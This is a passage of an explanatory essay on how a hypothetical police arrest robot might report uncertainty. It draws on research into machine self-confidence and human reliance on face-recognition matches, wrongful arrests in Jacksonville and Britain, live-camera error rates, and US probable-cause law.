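Words are quick to say over a radio, but one officer may take "probably" to mean 60 percent and another 95 percent. A police force could give words and colours fixed meanings. With the costs used earlier, the robot should ask an officer whenever the probability of a correct match is between 20 and 98 percent. If amber meant "ask", an officer who saw it would know what to do, but not where in that range the match fell.

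A method that produces better lists of candidate actions can still give less accurate confidence figures. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a model five times what a person in a kitchen video would do next, then merged the five ranked lists. The merging method that most often included the right action in its top ten also gave the least accurate confidence in its first choice. The study used recorded videos and did not test how people respond to such lists.

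The person being stopped needs to know other things: that the robot may have confused them with someone else, what the officer will check, and how they can help correct a mistake. The message "An officer is checking whether this is the right person" is probably more useful to them than a percentage. A silent pause could frighten them, because they can't tell whether the robot is unsure or about to grab them.

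A court needs a record made at the time. It should contain the error probability, the base rate behind it, the pictures, the software version and the threshold. It should also state what the reviewing officer saw before answering. If the officer saw only an amber light, the robot should still store the number that triggered it.

### Machine self-confidence

A robot can also report on separate parts of its competence. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call their method factorized machine self-confidence. It has five factors:

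- Outcome assessment estimates whether the robot's plan will produce an acceptable result.
- Solver quality compares the robot's planning method with a more powerful one that its developers trust.
- Model quality measures how well the robot's model of the world fits what happens.
- Alignment quality measures how well the programmed task matches what the user wants.
- Past experience covers how this robot and others did on similar tasks.

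The main example is a delivery vehicle that has to cross a road network without being caught by a pursuer. The vehicle simulates many trips to assess the outcome. The user sets the worst acceptable result, and the program compares how far the simulated results exceed it with how far they fall short, then converts the comparison to a score from −1 to 1.

To assess solver quality, the vehicle compares its simulated results with those the trusted planner would probably achieve. The trusted planner is too slow to run on the vehicle, so developers run it beforehand on sample tasks and train a second model to predict its results on new ones. The scale runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the two planners are about equally good. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) explains that each factor can have its own scale if users know which end means complete confidence.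 The robot calculates the values itself, whereas an earlier method needed experts to assign them in advance for every situation.

Users need to read the factors together. In one simulation, the planner stopped before it had found a good route, and every trip went badly. The outcome score was −1, which correctly predicted failure but could have led a user to blame the road network. A low solver score would have indicated that the planner was the problem. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting all the factors side by side, or only the worst one as a summary.

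The method includes detailed calculations for only the first two factors. Alignment is especially hard because there is no straightforward way to check that a robot's description of a task includes everything that matters to the user. The method also assumes that the robot's perception is correct, so it can't warn people when the robot has misidentified something. The success monitors described earlier have the same limitation.

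### Whether the reports help people

Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 people recruited online supervised the simulated delivery vehicle. Each participant saw maps of delivery problems and decided whether to approve or cancel each trip. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the pursuer caught the vehicle, and lost a little for cancelling. Some saw a report in words on the likely outcome, solver quality or both, while a control group saw no report.

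People who saw both reports performed significantly better than the other groups and trusted the vehicle slightly more. The researchers considered it a good sign that trust rose only slightly, because the deliveries were difficult and a large rise would have been unjustified.

Random reports are a useful comparison because any report might make a robot seem more trustworthy. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) compared informed reports with random ones and with no report. Participants could change how much control they left to the robot. Seeing a report significantly affected how they divided control, and the division tended to match the report. Informed reports raised trust slightly compared with no report. Participants also aborted more runs when they saw a report, perhaps because it made the task seem difficult.

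These results are encouraging for robots whose reports are accurate. But if people adjust their behaviour to whatever report they see, a badly calibrated report will lead them to take control at the wrong times. The participants were supervising navigation and could see the map, so they could judge some of the difficulty themselves. An officer checking a stranger's face may have much less independent information.

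### Relying on a face matcher

People rely on a machine well if they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested this with 129 people and 78 pairs of faces. Each pair appeared for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether the pictures showed the same person, then saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer and made a final decision. The researchers truthfully told them that the system was right on 92.3 percent of the pairs (72 of 78).

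The system's answers improved average accuracy at all three speeds, and most when people had the least time. But people with help were still less accurate on average than the system alone. They must therefore have overruled more correct answers than they corrected wrong ones:

final correct answers = 72 − correct answers overruled + wrong answers corrected

When the system was wrong, its answer made people less accurate than they had been on their own. An earlier version of the experiment used an easier test and found the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

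Showing people a score instead of a yes-or-no decision may help a little. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people either a real system's similarity score or just its decision. Only 10 percent of the face pairs showed different people. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the decision were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Every participant made at least one error on this test, although the system made none.

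These results could support letting an accurate system decide ordinary identity checks alone. Arrests are different because the human reviewer is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, a reviewer who accepted every answer would have scored 92.3 percent without catching any mistakes.

### Reviewing a list of look-alikes

Police reviewers often have to choose among many candidates. An affidavit published by NACDL (2019), an American association of criminal defence lawyers, describes systems that return up to a few hundred. New York's police system returned 200 or more. Some systems show a percentage such as "96.03%", others show a number such as 535 without giving the maximum, and others show no score.

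In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how well people review such lists. They used real Australian passport photographs and the kind of software the passport office used to look for fraud. For each photograph, the software searched more than a million others and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older picture of the person being searched for. Participants had to pick that person or say that nobody on the list matched.

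In the first experiment, 36 students were right on 45 percent of lists for adults, 41 percent for adolescents and 39 percent for children. The second experiment included passport staff and gave everyone 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport officers who review faces as part of their work | 24 | 48.1% |
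| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

The ordinary passport officers checked about 60 lists a day at work but did no better than the untrained group. Years of service made no measurable difference. The seven specialists chose the wrong person less often but missed the right person about as often as everyone else. With so few specialists, the study could not show whether training or natural ability made them better. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20 to 85 percent.

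In an older study, people reviewing lists of ten faces were wrong about 30 percent of the time. Those pictures were taken minutes apart, while the passport pictures of adults were nearly ten years apart on average. Ageing can explain why people failed to recognise the right person, but not why they made so many errors on lists that didn't include that person. White and colleagues concluded that the software had made the task harder by finding closer look-alikes than a human could have found in a small collection.

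Today's software is better at finding the right person, but when that person is missing from the database, it may return more convincing look-alikes. The choice of a look-alike is also weak evidence because the software selected the face for its resemblance.

Even an officer who walks over to the arrest robot and compares the passer-by in person with the police photograph could wrongly decide that they match. In White, Kemp and colleagues' *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else.

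### Seeing the program's answer first

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge whether 12 difficult pairs of faces showed the same person, and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label on a coloured background, green for "same person" and orange for "different people". The researchers labelled each pair "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels did not indicate the correct answer.

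| Label | Different people judged to be the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The label could have distracted people from the faces, or it could have changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two measures:

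sensitivity = z(hits) − z(false matches)

criterion = −½ × (z(hits) + z(false matches))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well people tell matching pairs from different ones, and a higher criterion means they require a closer resemblance to call a pair a match. Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a gap that could be due to chance. The criterion was 0.05 with "same" and 0.27 with "different", a clear difference. People could tell the faces apart about equally well with either label, but the "same" label made them accept a weaker resemblance.

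The label influenced volunteers equally whether they were told it came from a computer or a human, even though they were more likely to say they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that this influence is stronger when part of the face is covered. A reviewer may therefore depend on the program most when the picture gives the program the least information.

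Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested confidence scores and background information separately. They recruited 156 American adults online to compare pictures of real suspects with candidates that a face-recognition program had supposedly found. The candidates were presumably innocent people whom the researchers had found through image searches. They excluded seven participants who had guessed the study's purpose and analysed the answers of the other 149.

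In the task with scores, three candidates received scores of 98, 90 and 84 at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate with 98 at 4.21 for resemblance to the suspect, the one with 90 at 3.58 and the one with 84 at 3.20. The scores explained about 10 percent of the variation in ratings, leaving aside differences between participants. But the scores did not affect whom people chose. Of the 110 participants who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate.

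In the other task, one candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had been in prison when this crime took place, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. The researchers again assigned these details at random.

| Background information | Average resemblance rating | Share of the 84 participants who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
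| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The effect on ratings was small and only marginally significant, but a criminal record roughly doubled a candidate's chance of being picked. Even the man with a perfect alibi got a quarter of the choices, possibly because some participants noticed that he had been in prison but not when.

Stewart and Kukucka can't say whether stories influence people more than numbers do, because the task with scores used only white men's faces, the other task used only Black men's faces, and most participants were white. The participants were also untrained, and most did badly on a memory check about the candidates. But the study does show how readily people accuse someone when the right person is absent. In one task 74 percent of participants picked an innocent man, and in the other 57 percent did.

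### Whether a human check removes the error

Human review can reduce wrong identifications but not eliminate them. The station robot raises about nine true alerts and five false ones a day. If reviewers saw the label "same person" and made errors at the rates found in the experiment by Howard and colleagues, they would confirm about 6.5 of the true alerts and 1.25 of the false ones. Wrong identifications would fall from 36 percent of all alerts to 16 percent of confirmed alerts, but the police would also miss more than a quarter of the wanted people the robot had found.

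Such a reviewer could even be worse than no reviewer. With the earlier penalties of 10 for a wrongful arrest, 1 for a missed one and 0.2 for asking, the expected cost of asking about an average alert is

0.2 + 0.36 × 0.25 × 10 + 0.64 × 0.28 × 1 = 1.28

Hiding the label lowers the expected loss from asking a reviewer to 1.08, which is still more than the 0.64 from letting the person go. A reviewer who misses 30 percent of wanted people would have to confirm fewer than 7 percent of false alerts for asking to be worthwhile. These rates come from untrained volunteers and difficult pairs, so a trained examiner with good pictures may well do better. But police can't assume so without testing their reviewers on the kind of look-alikes that the robot flags. They could also treat a confirmation as a reason for a further check, such as a fingerprint, instead of an arrest.

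### Blind review and independent reviewers

In a blind review, the reviewer doesn't know what the program or anyone else concluded. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the scores, removing personal details and shuffling the candidates. They did not test these measures, but other experiments support them. In one that they cite, researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one.

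Reviewers who are told to ignore a program may still follow it. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, labels beside pairs of faces were right 60 percent of the time, wrong 20 percent of the time and "unresolved" the other 20 percent. According to Hua and colleagues, participants followed the labels despite the researchers' instructions to ignore them.

A compromise is to have reviewers record an answer before they see the score, then document any change. Wrong advice still reduced accuracy when Hua and colleagues used this order, but the first answer remains on record as separate evidence. Howard and colleagues suggest that a third party could combine the examiner's independent answer with the program's, and cite work in which combining answers improved accuracy.

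Blind review also makes a confirmation more informative. At the rates Howard and colleagues measured, a "same person" judgement has a likelihood ratio of 3.7 without a label (0.70 ÷ 0.19) and 2.9 after a "same" label (0.72 ÷ 0.25). But blind review doesn't make the faces easier to tell apart. White and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, and most people still got about half of them wrong.

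Police could add a second reviewer and act only if both reviewers confirm the match. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 19 percent of false alerts and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 3.6 percent of false alerts. But both will also confirm only 49 percent of true alerts, so police would miss more wanted people.

The reviewers' errors may not be independent, because a close look-alike can fool both of them. Suppose that 16 of every 100 false alerts involve look-alikes that everyone confirms, and that each reviewer also confirms three of the other 84. Each reviewer then wrongly confirms 19 percent of false alerts, and requiring both to confirm an alert only lowers that to about 16 percent. Howard and colleagues note that the same facial features may also mislead both people and programs.

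The second reviewer should not know the first one's answer. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants learned the decision of a fictional "super-recognizer", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces. Their own decisions moved towards that answer, and people who were good at recognising faces were no less affected. Strong video evidence improved accuracy overall but did not significantly weaken the bias. Courthouse Libraries BC, a legal library service, lists blind verification by a second reviewer among the things for lawyers to check in face-recognition cases.

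Testing reviewers before assigning them this work should also help, because their accuracy varies so much and experience doesn't predict it well. White and colleagues suggest building such tests into the software. In an ordinary search, picking any of the candidates can look like success. Police could also make some mistakes obvious by adding faces of people known to be innocent, such as people who died before the crime.

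### When the helper is unsure

A robot that asks for help may treat the answer as certain even when the person is guessing. The University of Cambridge's *How sure is sure?* describes research by Katherine Collins and colleagues on systems that accept human corrections. In one test, people labelled features of birds in photographs, such as whether a bird was red or orange, and said how certain they were. For handwritten digits and chest X-rays, the researchers simulated people's uncertainty. Training on uncertain labels helped the systems handle uncertain answers, but human involvement still lowered overall performance.

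An arrest robot should let officers answer "not sure" and state how sure they are. It shouldn't assume those statements are accurate, because Mueller's participants had only weak insight into how well they were doing. Police could test officers on pairs with known answers and measure a likelihood ratio for each level of certainty.

| Officer's blind answer | Invented likelihood ratio | Error probability after a 36 percent alert |
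|---|---|---|
| "Mostly certain it is the same person" | 8 | 6% |
| "Somewhat certain it is the same person" | 2 | 22% |
| "Not sure" | 1 | 36% |

The test pairs should again be as difficult as those the robot flags, since easy pairs would make the ratios too high.

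## What police have done with uncertain identifications

No robot has yet arrested anyone on its own, so the closest evidence of how police would treat a robot's uncertainty comes from their use of face-recognition software. In some cases, officers arrested people who were hundreds of miles away when the crime happened, after checks that relied on the same misleading resemblance as the software. Live face-recognition cameras have a better published record, partly because an officer standing beside the person can check who they are.

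### Jalil Richardson's 85 percent match

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met outside a supermarket. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran surveillance footage of the seller through face-recognition software, which matched the seller to Jalil Richardson, who lived about 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. Richardson's wife said an officer told them he was charged because of the 85 percent match, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home, job*.

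The sheriff's office gives a different account. In a statement published in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, it said the software had only helped to develop a possible suspect. The buyer and his or her brother then picked Richardson from a photo line-up at separate times. Both had spent about 30 minutes with the seller. On this account, the officers did look for more evidence, and two witnesses who had seen the seller for that long would have seemed convincing.

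The statement also called the similarity score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", which encourages people to read the score as a probability.

A calibrated probability might not have prevented the arrest. Suppose the software had correctly reported a 40 percent chance that Richardson was the seller, or odds of 0.67 to 1. In the earlier invented line-up example, a witness's pick had a likelihood ratio of 6 if police had found the suspect by ordinary means, but only 1.2 if they had found him through a face search.

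| How the detective counts each pick | Odds after two picks | Chance of a wrong identification |
|---|---|---|
| As for an ordinary suspect (6) | 24 to 1 | 4% |
| As for a suspect from a face search (1.2) | 0.96 to 1 | 51% |

A detective who started from an accurate probability but used the ordinary ratio would still have greatly underestimated the probability of error. Even the 51 percent figure depends on the two witnesses' errors being independent, but one look-alike can fool both.

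Police did not call Richardson's employer. Time sheets showed that he was at work in North Carolina during the sale, but his lawyer had to supply them. Even a detective who believed the chance of error was 4 percent had good reason to call. If a wrongful arrest counts as a harm of 10 on the earlier scale, an arrest with a 4 percent chance of error has an expected harm of 0.4. If employers' records would clear four out of five innocent suspects, the call would reduce that to 0.08. Waiting for an answer about a car sale also posed no obvious danger.

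Richardson found out about the warrant when he called police to his home about an unrelated disturbance. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and, according to Reason, another 53 in Jacksonville. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

### Robert Dillon's alibi

In 2023, a man tried to lure a 12-year-old child in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An investigator at a different agency, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran grainy surveillance pictures through facial recognition software, which returned Robert Dillon as a 93 percent match, according to Action News Jax. Dillon, who is from Fort Myers, told police he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that the match was the key evidence police used against his alibi. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

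The police should have used the alibi to test the face match, not the other way around. An alibi can come from sources that have nothing to do with the suspect's face. A face match is weak evidence against an alibi, because an innocent man who looks like the offender will match wherever he was.

Checking the alibi would have been worthwhile even if 93 percent had been a true probability. Suppose half of innocent men, but only one in 100 guilty men, could produce phone or work records placing them 300 miles away. Such records would be 50 times as likely if Dillon were innocent, so finding them would lower the chance that he was the man in the pictures from 93 to 21 percent.

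A calibrated probability would have been more likely to help Dillon than Richardson. The pictures were grainy, so a calibrated figure might have been far below 93 percent, which would have made it harder for officers to dismiss his alibi. But one mistaken match doesn't prove that the software was miscalibrated.

The case also involved two police forces, one that ran the search and one that made the arrest. Minor (2026) reports in *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* that Dillon is suing both. A handover like this can easily hide how uncertain an identification is, because the arresting officers may never see how poor the original picture was. An error probability would be useful to them only if it was passed on with the suspect's name.

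### The right face and the wrong man

In a third Jacksonville case, the software correctly matched the face, but police arrested an innocent man. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the arrest of a 38-year-old man whom Payne calls Nick. The photographs that police searched with were of Nick, but an impersonator had sent them. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time.

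A calibrated face matcher could have made this arrest more likely. It might correctly have reported a 99.9 percent chance that Nick was the man in the photographs, and an officer could have taken that as near proof of his guilt. But his guilt depended on whether he had sent the photographs, which only an investigation of the account or phone they came from could have established.

McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames officers for treating candidates as grounds for arrest when they were only leads. He contrasts this with the view of the sheriff in Pinellas County, also in Florida, that search results are never "matches". Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, seems to agree in principle. According to Reason, speaking about Dillon's case in 2025, he said he would probably throw anyone out of his office who offered a face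 match as their whole case for an arrest. In Richardson's case, officers also had two line-ups, but the match had already weakened them as evidence.

### How many wrongful arrests are known

Reason reported in June 2026 that the American Civil Liberties Union had counted at least 15 people arrested in the United States since 2019 because of false face matches. The count includes Richardson and Dillon. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Action News Jax that most people in the known cases were people of colour, and that Black people were the largest group.

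The true number is probably higher. Someone may never learn that a face search led police to them. Courts can also expunge the record of a case, as a judge ordered in Nick's, which would normally hide it from anyone compiling a list. A person who pleads guilty to get out of jail would probably be missing from the list too.

The count of 15 wrongful arrests also can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches or arrests to divide it by. The harm in a single case can still be severe. Angela Lipps, a grandmother, spent about six months in jail after a wrong match.

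### A crisp packet taken for a gun

Police can also act when a machine misidentifies an object. Taki Allen was carrying a crisp packet that a camera system identified as a gun. A false gun alert can bring armed officers to someone within minutes, leaving the person no time to produce employment records or get a lawyer.

People could die if a gun-detection system misses a real gun, so its owner has good reason to set a low threshold for alerts. Real guns are also rare among the things people carry, so many alerts will be false. Under the earlier decision rule, the system should then send more alerts to a person to check rather than act on weaker evidence. The check can be quick, since a person looking at the picture can often tell a packet from a pistol.

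A calibrated probability would be more useful for gun alerts than it was in Jacksonville. If the system reported an 80 percent chance that the object was harmless, a dispatcher could send someone to look before sending armed officers, or at least tell the officers that the alert was probably wrong. The officers would need to receive the probability along with the report of a gun.

### Searches of stored photographs in Britain

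British police use retrospective face recognition to search for a suspect whose picture they already have, for example from CCTV. They mostly search the Police National Database, which, according to POST, holds over 16.5 million facial records. The software lists the most similar faces, an operator checks them, and a possible match goes to the investigating officer.

Liberty's *Facial Recognition* says one such search led to the arrest of Alvi Choudhury for a burglary he did not commit, in a town he had never visited. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that wants much stricter limits on the technology, says police held him for nine hours. It also lists a roofer from Harlesden, London, whose wrongful arrest led to a court case.

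An accurate error probability might have made officers more cautious about Choudhury, particularly if it took into account how far he lived from the burglary. Someone who lives far away is generally less likely to be the burglar than someone who lives nearby. But the officers could have noticed the distance without any calculation and asked whether anything else connected him with the town where the burglary happened.

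In November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published the first broad examination of whether officers make such checks. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* summarises the findings. The inspectors judged the searches valuable and proportionate when used appropriately. The searches let police identify suspects, missing people and the dead quickly, and reduce the need to publish people's pictures in appeals for information. But some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to make further enquiries to corroborate a possible match.

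The inspectors' report, as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, says some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. Experienced investigators generally understood the software's limits.

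A Home Office survey published alongside the report suggests that the misunderstanding is common. A face match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of the officers surveyed were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. The 779 respondents used the national database, so they should have known more than most officers. But they were only 13 percent of those eligible, and the rest may be better or worse informed.

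An error probability might help these officers, because it is hard to treat a match as proof when the screen also shows a 30 percent chance that it is the wrong person. But the officers in Jacksonville had a figure below 100 percent and still made the arrests, so a force would have to tie the figure to a rule. For example, it could forbid any arrest until a second officer has recorded evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance.

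### Changing the threshold, and changing it back

In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory found that the database's software produced more false positives for some demographic groups. British police then raised the match threshold, which reduced both false positives and successful matches. According to Biometric Update, the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold later that month after feedback from officers.

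Lowering the threshold was not necessarily unreasonable, because an unidentified offender may go on to hurt someone. But it shifted the risk towards innocent people, and more towards some groups than others. Police would face the same pressure with an arrest robot that correctly reported how likely it was to be wrong. If the robot held back from too many arrests, they could raise the chance of error at which it holds back.

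The inspectors could not be certain whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The forces kept poor records, so this does not rule out such arrests. Biometric Update reports that forces often lacked the information to judge how well the searches worked. National rules require each force to audit 1 percent of its records. According to LBC, only two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 submitted incomplete figures or none.

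Without such records, nobody can give British officers a calibrated probability, because that requires knowing how often matches at each score turned out to be right. The police have many searches to draw on. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectors as reporting 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 percent of which returned at least one possible match. Biometric Update puts the yearly total above 300,000. The 74 percent does not measure accuracy, because a possible match can be the wrong person.

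A 1 percent audit of 291,341 searches would cover about 2,900, and about 2,200 of those would have returned a possible match. If auditors found out whether each match was correct, the forces could estimate error rates for seven ranges of scores with about 300 cases in each. Auditors would have difficulty checking the matches that investigators dropped without finding out who the person was. Leaving those out would make the software look more accurate than it is.

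The pictures used in these searches also vary widely in quality. Auditors found that users had uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. An error rate measured on clear pictures would understate how often searches with these images go wrong. Software could reject such an image or prompt the user for a better one, a simple form of abstention.

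Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs' council, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's possibilities and said policing remained committed to using the searches ethically, proportionately and responsibly. Critics quoted in the same coverage were alarmed that officers treated a result as evidence rather than "a probability score", as Big Brother Watch calls it. The campaigners and the Jacksonville sheriff's office disagree about nearly everything else, but both mistakenly describe a similarity score as a kind of probability. If critics of the police make this mistake, busy officers are likely to make it too unless the display is clearer.

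### Results from live cameras

Live face recognition is closer to what the arrest robot would do. A camera scans people as they walk past, software compares their faces with a watchlist, and officers nearby decide whether to stop someone after an alert. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, reports that in a pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police switched on the cameras and monitored them remotely while officers waited in the street to make stops and arrests.

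The published numbers of false alerts are very low.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per million faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon pilot | Almost 500,000 | 1 | About 2 |
| Essex Police | 383,000 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Western Australia trial | 1,380,882 | 9 | 6.5 |

All three sets of figures come from the police. The Metropolitan Police had not released the full evaluation of the Croydon pilot, so Statewatch could not verify the force's claim. The Essex figure comes from the force's data protection assessment, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The Australian figures cover five months, and Bot Mutiny notes that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

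These rates look tiny because, as at the invented station, almost no one who passes a camera is on the watchlist. They don't measure what share of the alerts were wrong.

The Western Australian trial led to 122 arrests. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at most 9 of the 131 alerts, or about 7 percent, were wrong. That is still a good result, but 7 percent is far higher than the rate of 6.5 per million faces scanned. If the same cameras had found only three wanted people in the same crowd and given nine false alerts, 75 percent of the alerts would have been wrong, with the same rate per face scanned.

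Only ten of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false, or about 0.5 percent. This is strong evidence that most live alerts in London identify the right person, though another force might not do as well with a different camera, watchlist or crowd.

A perfect rate from a small deployment can mean very little. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a government record, covers three days and ten ferry sailings at Holyhead, in Wales. One camera scanned 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 people at a threshold of 0.64. It raised no alerts, and the record gives an incorrect alert rate of 0. By the earlier arithmetic on trials, that result rules out only false-alert rates above about 0.15 percent, even if every face was an independent trial. At a station with 50,000 passers-by a day, that rate would mean about 74 false alerts. Because there were no alerts,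 the record also can't show what share of alerts would be wrong.

Still, the record has the columns that a police force should publish: the threshold, the size of the watchlist, the number of faces seen, the numbers of correct and incorrect alerts, and how officers responded to them. Outsiders can use these to calculate both rates.

A system with few false alerts may also have problems that those figures do not measure. Essex Police paused its cameras after a University of Cambridge study found racial bias in the technology, according to Liberty. One false alert is far too few to compare the risk for different groups, and it gives no information about the wanted people the cameras missed.

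### What an arrest count leaves out

Police and ministers often cite arrests as proof that live face recognition cameras work. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests with them between September 2024 and September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* reports that the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, has credited face recognition with 1,700 arrests by that force. Some of the people arrested may have been dangerous.

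An arrest does not show that the software was right or that the person was guilty. Richardson's and Dillon's arrests would also have counted as successes on the day. The British government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from live cameras. A correct alert may not lead to an arrest, because watchlists can include missing people whom the police only want to find. If the 962 arrests and the 2,067 true alerts cover the same year, fewer than half of the true alerts ended in an arrest.

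Even the count of false alerts depends on what officers do. Police record an alert as false only after someone finds out that the flagged person is not the one on the watchlist. If the person walks away and officers never learn who he is, they have no sound basis for counting the alert as true or false. Police using the arrest robot should therefore also publish the number of alerts that were never confirmed as either.

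### Why a check on the street is easier

The worst documented harms in this section came from searches of stored photographs, in which officers looked for a suspect after the crime. Live alerts have some built-in advantages, because the police choose where to put the camera and the watchlist photograph is of a person they have already named. After an alert, the officer can ask the passer-by for identification and correct a false match within minutes. Richardson had no such chance, because he was in another state when the Jacksonville police named him and was in jail by the time he could answer them.

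The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also found more problems with stored-photograph searches than with live cameras when it audited the Metropolitan Police. It made 18 recommendations about the searches, three of them urgent, and 11 about live cameras, none of them urgent, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. It rated the safeguards for both as "reasonable" overall. The audit examined data protection, so it is only indirect evidence about mistaken arrests.

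The arrest robot would keep the advantage of a live alert only if someone checked the person's identity before it detained them. With the earlier example costs, an alert with a 0.5 percent chance of error passes the 98 percent threshold for detaining someone without asking, because the expected cost of a wrongful arrest is 0.05 and a check costs 0.2. But an officer who is already there may need only a short conversation and a look at an identity card. If that costs less than 0.05 and would catch nearly every mistake, the robot should wait for it, even when its chance of error is as low as in the best published results.

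## Whether a probability can justify an arrest

In London, about one live alert in 200 is false, which might seem good enough for a robot to make arrests without asking anyone. The argument for letting it do so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Police may arrest someone when it is probable enough that the person committed an offence.
2. A robot can state that probability accurately.
3. So a high enough number from the robot justifies an arrest.

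### Probable cause in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, including unreasonable arrests. To arrest someone, police need "probable cause", which roughly means a reasonable ground for believing the person guilty. The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). Police had received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs, and had confirmed much of it themselves. The Court rejected fixed tests for judging such tips. It held that a magistrate should consider all the circumstances together and decide whether there is a "fair probability" that a search will find evidence.

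A fair probability can be below 50 percent. In another case that year, four of the nine justices wrote that an officer's belief need not be "more likely true than false", according to *Probable Cause with Teeth* (2020). The Congressional Research Service also places probable cause among the standards below 50 percent.

In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an arrest made when police could not tell which of three men owned the drugs they had found. An officer had stopped the men's car in 1999 and found $763 in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the back-seat armrest. None of the men would say who owned the money or the drugs, so he arrested all three. Pringle, the front-seat passenger, later confessed and said the others had not known about the drugs, and police released the other two.

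If exactly one of the three men in the car had been guilty and nothing distinguished them, each would have had a one-in-three chance of being guilty. The Court did not calculate this chance, and said nobody could reduce probable cause to percentages. It upheld Pringle's arrest because an officer could reasonably infer that any or all of the men knew about the cocaine. They were together in a small car, and a drug dealer is unlikely to bring along an innocent person who could give evidence against him.

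The Court also repeated that suspicion must be "particularized", meaning it must concern the person arrested. In an earlier case, police with a warrant to search a bar and its bartender had also searched the customers, and the Court ruled that being in the bar did not justify the search. In another, an informant in a car had named one man as his supplier of forged ration coupons, which left no reason to suspect the other passenger. *The Pringle Case's New Notion of Probable Cause* (2004) describes a tension between requiring suspicion of the individual and accepting a probability below one half.

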